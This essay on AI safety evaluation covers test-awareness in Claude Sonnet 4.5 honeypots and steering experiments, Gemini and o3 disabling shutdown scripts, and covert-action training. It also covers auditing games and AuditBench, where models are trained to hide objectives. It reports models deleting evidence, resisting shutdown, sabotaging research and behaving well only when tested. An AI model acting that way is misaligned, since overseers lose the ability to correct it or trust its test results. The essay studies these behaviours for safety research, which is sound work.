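The test consisted of 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's private techniques to students. Emails reveal that a scan could soon expose this, and that the assistant could delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, took the wrong action in about 11% of the scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, reports a rate of zero for the new version. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test in more than 80% of its answers.

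Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described this as a case where the test had stopped working. The team said Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the rate of misaligned actions rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic's report supports the main point but not every detail.

Sonnet 4.5, for example, had probably not become better at recognising tests. The AI Security Institute tried an early version in its own scenarios and found that it mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it to sort scenarios into tests and real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 may mainly have become more likely to mention that it recognised a test.

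### The steering experiment

Sonnet 4.5 rarely did anything wrong when it mentioned the test, but that doesn't show that recognising the test made it behave well. Anthropic looked for a causal link by using steering vectors, directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one of these vectors, the researchers ran two short texts through the model. One described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token:

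v = h(testing) − h(conversation).

Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out, so v should mostly represent the difference between a test and a real conversation. While the model worked through a honeypot, the researchers replaced its activations h at every token with

h′ = h − c × v,

where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers chose c by trial and error and discarded garbled answers. They made four vectors from pairs of texts and took ten more from SAE components that seemed to respond to related ideas, such as fiction or suspicious content.

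All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Their effect on its actions varied much more, as Anthropic also found when it repeated the experiment on two other tests:

| Test | Answers mentioning a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
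| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The roughly 8% figure is therefore the highest of 14 results on one test. Most vectors gave between 1% and 5%, or zero. Picking the highest result tends to exaggerate an effect. If every vector had a true rate of 3% and the results were independent, at least one would still reach 8% about 1 time in 7.

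Any large disturbance to a network might make it behave badly, so Anthropic also subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE components. This reduced mentions of testing less than subtracting the chosen vectors did, and it caused no misaligned actions. The result is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered, at least for the ten that also came from SAE components, because the researchers gave those and the random components the same magnitude. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from pairs of texts, because the researchers did not match their magnitude.

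Two changes of equal size can also differ in how much they damage a model's reasoning. A participant in the discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* expects future controls to match the loss of performance rather than the size of the change. Anthropic's example shows why that would help. In the scenario about the students, the unaltered model refused to delete the evidence. With one vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves. It may have stopped treating the scenario as a test, or just reasoned less well.

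Alternatively, some vectors may have combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting such a vector would cause misconduct even if awareness had no effect. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, because the pairs of texts did not mention good or bad behaviour.

The researchers also checked whether the SAE components mattered when nobody altered them. They took ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four components predicted only slightly better than chance which answers were misaligned. Awareness of tests therefore seems to somewhat influence ordinary answers, but these components explain little of the variation.

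### What the experiment shows about ordinary use

The model took no misaligned actions in 100 honeypots, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3% on its rate of misaligned actions. One steering vector raised the rate to 8–9%. The two results are consistent because the bound applies only under the original test conditions, in which the model usually recognised that it was being tested.

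The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use either, because honeypots are deliberately extreme and customers do not use a model with altered activations. The experiment shows that the zero rate depended partly on something that may be missing outside tests, but it can't show what the rate is there.

Other evidence suggests that the model had really improved. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in over 40% of the scenarios, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with its awareness suppressed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 became misaligned more often than the final one under the same steering, so later training had apparently done more than teach the model to recognise tests. Anthropic also saw no significant difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in pilot use. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the model improved in situations it could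 easily have met in real use, where it could not have known it was being tested. The honeypot results alone are weaker evidence, because with only 100 prompts the difference between 8% and Sonnet 4's 11% could easily be chance.

Google DeepMind's team wrote that the model deliberately chose the ethical action in order to pass the test, which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic pointed out that the behaviour need not be strategic, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. If a model only needs a reminder, a developer might be able to supply one in ordinary use, but a model that is trying to pass would presumably treat the reminder as another sign of a test.

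Researchers could learn how far to trust steering by trying it on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms that act differently when they are being evaluated. If using steering to suppress such a model's awareness of being evaluated makes it act as it does elsewhere, the method has worked in a case where researchers can check the result, though only for a flaw that was deliberately trained into the model.

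Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations. The model had often mentioned the test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided shutdown

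In the Gemini case, researchers found a good explanation without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so it could finish a set of problems. One interpretation was that models were developing a drive to survive.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works in a computer terminal, where it runs a command to get each maths problem and has to submit its answers at the end. After the third request, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The model can also find the shutdown script and disable it.

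The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. By this strict definition, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. The other 93% included attempts to disable the script, but also harmless actions such as submitting answers early or looking at a file. Counting all of these as resistance would give an alarming and misleading resistance rate of 93%.

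The researchers then told Gemini in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, and the rate rose to 84%. They read its written reasoning in the remaining runs. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least save its progress. They guessed that Gemini could not tell which of two instructions came first, and they tested the guess by changing the instructions. Each row shows the result of 1,000 runs:

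| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. This meets most of the requirements of the knowledge standard, because the researchers had an explanation, changed the supposed cause, got the predicted effect and found that it held for two models from another company. The result would also count as progress by the engineering standard, because a few sentences were enough to remove the failure in this environment.

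However, the clarified instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because in some runs it had apparently tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from clarifying which instruction took priority.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Palisade wrote its own clarified prompts, one of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, resistance mostly fell with these prompts but did not disappear, and in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put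 general instructions, than when it came from the user.

Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than their own prompts, which they took as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording. That is plausible, but if every clarification that fails is judged not clear enough, no result can contradict the explanation. In the last row of the table, the researchers removed the conflict and the resistance disappeared. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on finding the right words.

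### What the explanation left open

In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a critic argued that the experiment still showed what people had worried about. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, the critic said, so a model that pursues goals competently will tend to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own survival. The critic added that an explicit instruction can prevent this in one case, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that Gemini was pursuing a task the user had set, and that a user who controls the goal can also set limits on it. He was more worried about models with long-term goals of their own, and no longer considered this environment evidence of such goals.

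The researcher and the critic disagreed more about which danger matters most than about the experiment. The results with the clarified prompt support the researcher's claim that instructions can override the behaviour in current models, but they do not show what a model will do when no instruction covers the situation, which was the critic's question. Google DeepMind's team accepted that shutdown resistance could return in a modified environment, and saw its results as evidence of a risk of accidents, not of a model pursuing its own agenda.

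Another reader thought the original instruction had been clear enough, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let anyone who tried to take their pen have it, would not hide the pen. The researchers answered that the model often behaved as if it were in an escape room, where players told that picking up the key will end the game assume that getting round the warning is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning gave this some support. In 89% of the runs where it had been told in advance to allow shutdown but failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Recognising a test seems to have made Gemini look more dangerous, though it had made Sonnet 4.5 look safer.

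### Training against covert actions

Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell whether a safety method has worked. Suppose a test measures covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate in the test is

P(covert action) = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀,

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, p₁ is the rate of covert actions in those runs, and p₀ is the rate in the others.

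In an invented example, a model takes covert actions in 2% of the runs in which it thinks it is being tested and 12% of the runs in which it does not. If it recognises the test in 20% of test runs, the measured rate is 10%. If training raises that share to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 4%. In ordinary use, where the model thinks it is being tested only 5% of the time, the rate is 11.5% both before and after training.

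Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, faced this problem in 2025, when it worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions. The training made covert actions much rarer in tests, but the models also said more often that they were being tested. To separate the two effects, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested and less common when they added them, The Decoder reports. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models' awareness of the test.

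This method estimates p₀ and p₁ more directly than comparing runs in which the model happened to mention a test with runs in which it did not, since those runs may differ in other ways. But it changes only what the model has written. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done in the file-deletion scenario, and the estimate of p₀ will then be too low.

The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. The same training suppressed the behaviour, but hostile prompts could bring it back, so a good score after training did not mean the goal was gone. In March 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight had also increased during training aimed at capabilities, so developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out safety training.

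### How far awareness still distorts scores

By 2026, verbalised awareness was common, and not only in Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a group called Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its effect on behaviour was less clear. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

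When Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes two possible explanations from the company. The model might really be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use, or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check real users' requests. The steering results fit both explanations, and thezvi thought it should not be too hard to find out which is right.

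In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score meant that a judge and an investigator with interpretability tools had found that awareness influenced a particular choice. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how the choices had changed, or even whether they had become better or worse. Without such an estimate, readers can't use the 43% to correct any of the safety scores.

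*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which two Anthropic models could cheat on a task. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice called the result very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment. If the result holds up, a method of interpreting scores that worked for Fable 5.1 would no longer work for Fable 5.2.

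Awareness is also hard to summarise in one number. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between the tests was significant, so a model that scores high on one measure of awareness may not score high on another. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that suppressing awareness as a whole is an unreliable aim, because models interpret tests in different ways that affect their behaviour differently.

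OpenAI found strong evidence for this by comparing tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs but only 5% to 24% of real cases.

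Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose improved performance when the stated purpose was correct and worsened it when it was wrong. When models worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When they assumed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But a developer who knew only that the models recognised the test would probably have expected the score to overstate their performance in real cases, when it understated it.

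### Whether more realistic tests would be enough

An engineer might reply that this is an argument for better tests rather than explanations. If a test reproduces real use closely enough, the two will have the same failure rate, whatever causes the failures. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Sonnet 4.5 and called for more realistic scenarios.

The best support for this reply comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of difficult prompts did in all 4 comparisons. Eight or more successes in 11 would happen by chance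 about 11% of the time, so the first result is encouraging but not conclusive. If the method holds up, a company could estimate how often common failures occur without explaining them, much as it can for a jailbreak filter.

Evaluators still have to establish that the simulation is realistic for the model they are testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Infobae reports that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can expose even simulations based on real conversations. A low rate of mentions does not rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Steering the model, or changing what it believes the test is for, can help explain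 its score by showing whether the score depends on that belief.

Realistic tests also contain very few of the situations that worry people most. Roughly 300 chances to destroy evidence are needed to show that a model does so less than 1% of the time. If such a chance arises in one conversation in a million, a developer would have to replay about 300 million conversations to see that many. Developers therefore invent these situations, and the rarer and more dramatic a situation is, the harder it is to make it look real.

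A realistic test alone would not have explained the Gemini result either. A company could have reproduced its customers' terminals perfectly and measured 7%, 84% or 100% compliance, depending on how the instructions were worded. Without an explanation, it would not have known to hold the wording fixed. Google DeepMind later found something similar in other tests of scheming. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), misbehaviour dropped to almost nothing without language that stressed the model's goal, and businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. A business therefore has reason to expect a lower rate of misbehaviour than the test showed.

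Conflicting instructions explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided its own shutdown, but they may not explain another result in the same article, from researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Their prompts did not stress any goal, yet Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. Somebody would have to investigate this behaviour separately.

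Tests are hardest to interpret if a model can recognise an audit and conceal its aims. Redwood Research argues that a good score would then be weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would get one too. It suggests that developers measure the abilities a model would need to evade an audit, such as noticing the audit, and use the results to decide how much to trust a good score.

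## Auditing games as a measure of understanding

A developer who fears that a model might conceal its aims needs to know how good the auditors are. An ordinary audit can't show this, because an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether the model is harmless or the auditors missed something. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other people who don't know the aim try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the auditors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts this as a proxy task that tests understanding, but auditors may be able to find the aim without understanding much about it.

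### The 2025 game

Sam Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The builders trained a language model to pursue whatever reward models rate highly, and to conceal this. Reward models score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human raters. They make systematic mistakes, so a language model can earn high scores for things people don't like.

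Part of the training used invented documents. In an example from Sheshadri and colleagues, who later adopted the method, an Oxford study discovers that reward models across the industry share unexplained preferences, and people joke online about AI recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Marks considers it a strength of the 2025 model that some of its bad behaviour followed from its aim without being trained directly.

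Four teams looked for the model's hidden aim, and three found it. Some of the methods people tried on this model required only prompting, for example to make it write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal what it hides as an assistant. Others required its activations, or its training data, which auditors could search by meaning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the aim by inspecting SAE components. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thought the data search obviously helped a lot.

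The game's model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, and Marks attributes about 30% of that to developing and testing the method of training on documents. Human auditors are also scarce, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore tried AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the 2025 game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%.

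### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

One test model can't show which auditing tools work in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, has 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. All 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

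The builders trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two ways to implant it and two ways to train the model to conceal it. They implanted it with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model on example answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and for half of the models they also penalised answers that confessed to it. In the first version of the benchmark, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and on about 2% after concealment training with penalties.

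The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and give it general instructions, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any guess captures the hidden behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations gets 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
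|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of half-written answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations staged by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

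In the most successful tool, another language model writes 20 or 100 openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, without the usual markers that separate user from assistant. A model that isn't acting as an assistant may reproduce text similar to its training documents. None of the three best tools requires examining the model's internals. Interpretability tools, which do, helped with some models but did worse overall.

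The scoring lets the agent make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to decide whether a model is clean. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for false alarms by including two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor, working with an automated one, classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right 1 time in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so in that respect they were easier targets than AuditBench's models.

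### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. They asked a judge who knew the hidden behaviour whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent.

One reason is that the agent didn't use them enough. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Automatic batches reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but an agent that had to write each opening itself found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

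Some tools also produced false leads. Honesty steering uses a steering vector made by contrasting honest and dishonest answers, and the agent sees both the normal and steered answers to each question. When steered, the model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries asked questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

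Even accurate evidence requires interpretation. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, SAEs showed components for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. A judge who knows the answer can easily see the connection, but an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis among many.

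Treutlein and colleagues found that good evidence can also be lost when results are combined. Their automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for the five models and usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. But its overall report and average scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models, because the harmless models also showed odd behavior fairly often and averaging hid the clear cases. The human auditor found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

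A low score can therefore reflect how a tool was built or used rather than what the underlying method can do. Honesty steering is the strongest example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a success rate of about 83–91% on document-trained AuditBench models, using an honesty vector made in a different way. On the same groups of models, the original tool reached 35–39%, and an agent with no steering reached 42–44%. Anyone who had used AuditBench to decide which methods to fund might have dropped honesty steering just before it became one of the best tools for these models. The improved tool is still unproven on models trained with transcripts, which are harder to audit.

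### How the planted flaw affects the result

The tool that scored 58.0% overall succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without penalties for confessing, and in 82.6% on those with penalties. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. The same tool would have scored about 45% if three quarters of AuditBench's models had been trained on transcripts, and about 71% if three quarters had been trained on documents. Nobody knows which mixture best represents the flaws that future models will acquire by accident.

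How much interpretability tools helped also depended on the training. On document-trained models without penalties, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with penalties, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. For transcript-trained models with penalties, the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

One possible explanation is that some models displayed their hidden behaviour more strongly than others. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this with 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some versions than in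 others, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how real flaws arise than adding them afterwards. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in large ones.

Training a flaw into a model can also introduce others. In the first version of AuditBench, many of the models penalised for confessing finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An unplanned quirk like this could help an auditor pick out an altered model without finding the planted behaviour, or distract an auditor looking for it.

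### Marks's proposal

In August 2025, before AuditBench existed, Marks proposed that people who develop auditing tools judge their work by how much it raises an agent's success rate on a standard set of auditing games. He pointed out that researchers who design network architectures, speed up computation or develop reinforcement learning already have metrics to improve. Those metrics are imperfect, but most people in each field agree that improving them is usually progress.

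He gave the example of model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, such as earlier and later versions of one model. Researchers typically apply their diffing method and check whether the results look right. Marks proposed that they instead give the method to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent gets better at discovering, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave more generally. Another research group could then test a rival method on the same task.

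Marks cautioned that his field had only one good model for open-ended audits at the time. His team had to use it both to develop and to test its agent, which risked tuning the agent to that model. He wanted many more test models, including some with flaws that nobody had planted, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. He also expected the tests to need revision as AI systems changed. He concluded only that agents' success in auditing games is the right kind of measure of progress.

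### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo's main objection was that major scientific advances, especially what Thomas Kuhn called revolutionary science, change which quantities matter. Ngo argued that nobody before Darwin could have listed the problems in biology that evolution would solve, because making that list is about as hard as inventing the theory. If physicists after Galileo had organised their field around improving a number, they would not have known which number to choose and would have missed most of the progress that followed.

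He also thought that bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead people astray, and that metrics for alignment will probably be bad. He wanted junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment better than anyone else does, not optimising somebody else's metric. Ngo thought alignment is such a serious problem largely because the field of machine learning has pursued better scores instead of deep explanations of how artificial minds work.

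Ngo also classed work towards a known metric as engineering. He thinks some people should do this work, for example on cybersecurity, but that they won't get far without a scientific foundation.

Marks complained that newcomers don't know what to work on, that the field is hard to expand and that nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding. Ngo replied that a young science should look like this. Researchers are uncertain because the subject is confusing, Ngo argued, and making them more confident would make their work less accurate. Einstein's thought experiments about riding on a beam of light would also have been hard to explain to recruits. Ngo added that research can get feedback without a shared metric, because experiments provide it and good scientists can judge their own work.

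In a comment on Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach to interpretability, Ngo made the related argument that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. He feared that asking researchers to justify projects by their expected impact steers them away from the curiosity that produces such discoveries. One reply was that most progress comes from small improvements.

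Newton and Darwin made breakthroughs without a plan for using them. Their examples don't show how often curiosity leads to a breakthrough, because the many people whose curiosity led to none are not famous. A funder would need to know that rate to decide how much undirected research to support.

### Marks's replies

Marks answered that Ngo's argument applies to any concrete problem that people set for a field, because a revolution could make the problem irrelevant whether or not they can score the answers. He said that if Ngo accepts that setting problems can be useful, Ngo needs to explain what is wrong with auditing games in particular.

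Marks shared Ngo's dislike of bad metrics and said he often criticised colleagues for proposing bad problems. But he wanted to discuss the merits of one metric, which he had proposed after long thought and several technical advances, and was not asking people to invent metrics for everything. He conceded that confusion is natural in a young field, but argued that the field should still welcome an advance that makes it easier to see which research is succeeding.

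Marks thought that reinforcement learning research had produced deep insights into exploration and learning, even though it had not explained the psychology of the resulting systems. Marks compared this to physics, which nobody considers a failure for not explaining societies. Ngo replied that these researchers had some insights, but that the same was true of Galileo.

Another commenter supported Marks for different reasons, describing alignment as an engineering goal that needs some science. The commenter argued that people want AI systems to have particular properties, and that understanding is valuable as a means to that. In most sciences, an outsider can check a prediction much more easily than make a discovery. If results in AI safety are hard to check, newcomers have to trust a few leading researchers, which Ngo also wants to avoid. A reliable metric would reduce that dependence. The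 commenter added that engineering can advance well ahead of science.

The propeller tests at Stanford support that last point. But Durand and Lesley measured what aircraft designers needed to know, and could apply their results to full-sized propellers. An auditing score measures success on planted flaws, and nobody has a rule for converting that score into a success rate on natural ones.

### Doubts about the test models

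Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the proposal reasonable, but he worried most that test models would differ too much from the systems he fears. Current models don't keep secrets reliably, so auditors can often uncover the secrets just by prompting the models in enough ways. He doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. If he is right, AuditBench's ranking of tools could be misleading, since the best tools there are ways of prompting the model. He also noted that a tool might help an AI agent by making up for its lack of persistence, and so be of little use to a person who could work harder.

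The difference matters because of what a developer infers from a clean audit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would detect the aim 90% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a natural hidden aim before an audit. If auditors find 90% of planted aims but only 30% of natural ones, the chance that the model has such an aim after a clean audit is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. One commenter on Marks's proposal would hesitate to trust a clean audit even if the method had found every planted flaw, because a capable system might exploit whatever the auditors don't know how to measure.

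Roger thought that building good test models was the hard part and that the auditing agents mattered much less. He expected each tool to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model. He would therefore look for models on which every existing method fails, then for a technique that clearly works on them. He would care much less about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. He suspected that auditing might advance through separate tricks, each solving one part of the problem.

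Marks agreed about the test models but defended the agents, because they let a single researcher repeat an audit many times during a project. He also took gradual improvements more seriously than Roger did.

Some of AuditBench's results fit Roger's expectation. In one group of models that oppose AI regulation, an agent with chat alone succeeded in 1 run out of 16, while agents with either of two kinds of automatic batch succeeded in 15. Other results fell in between, such as 8 out of 16 with SAEs. An average over all 56 models hides these differences, so a developer choosing a set of tools would learn more from a table of which tool finds which flaw.

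### Detecting a flaw and understanding it

Auditors can win a game with very little understanding of the model. Marks notes that the 2025 model's secret is more or less written out in some of its training documents, so an auditor who finds one, or gets the model to recite one, learns most of the answer at once. Winning this way is a success for somebody deciding whether to release the model. It shows that the auditor can search data or write good prompts, but not that anyone can explain how the model works.

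An auditor can also find only part of a flaw. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor examined "student" models trained from flawed ones. When the flaw concerned animal welfare, the auditor typically identified the model's support for animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. Such an answer could count as a success, depending on how strictly the judge reads "captures the behaviour".

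Prediction is a better test of how much the auditor knows. In a hypothetical experiment, two auditors both report that a model cares about animals. Researchers then show them 100 new prompts about animals, half from users who want to harm one and half from users who don't, and ask which prompts will make the model withhold information. An auditor who knows only the topic may pick all 100 and be right about 50. An auditor who knows that the model withholds information only when the user wants to harm an animal should get nearly all of them right.

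The researchers would also need a prediction from someone who has seen the same conversations but not used the tool being tested. If that person predicts equally well, the tool did not improve the prediction, even if it helped an auditor find the flaw sooner.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model gave the wrong range for the results of a short program that picks a random number, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names therefore caused most of the errors.

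The researchers collected many such cases automatically, for about $1–2 each. They then gave an agent the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three interpretability tools: SAEs, a model trained to describe activations in words, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had helped in auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same with agents from two other companies.

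Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find than natural mistakes because they show up as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which part is responsible. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

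This is the best evidence so far that success in auditing games can come from detection alone, but it is not conclusive because the two kinds of study used different models and behaviours as well as different questions. The agents could read activations but not change them, because experimenting on the model would have nearly revealed the answer. Some of the effects may also have been impossible to predict without testing them, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

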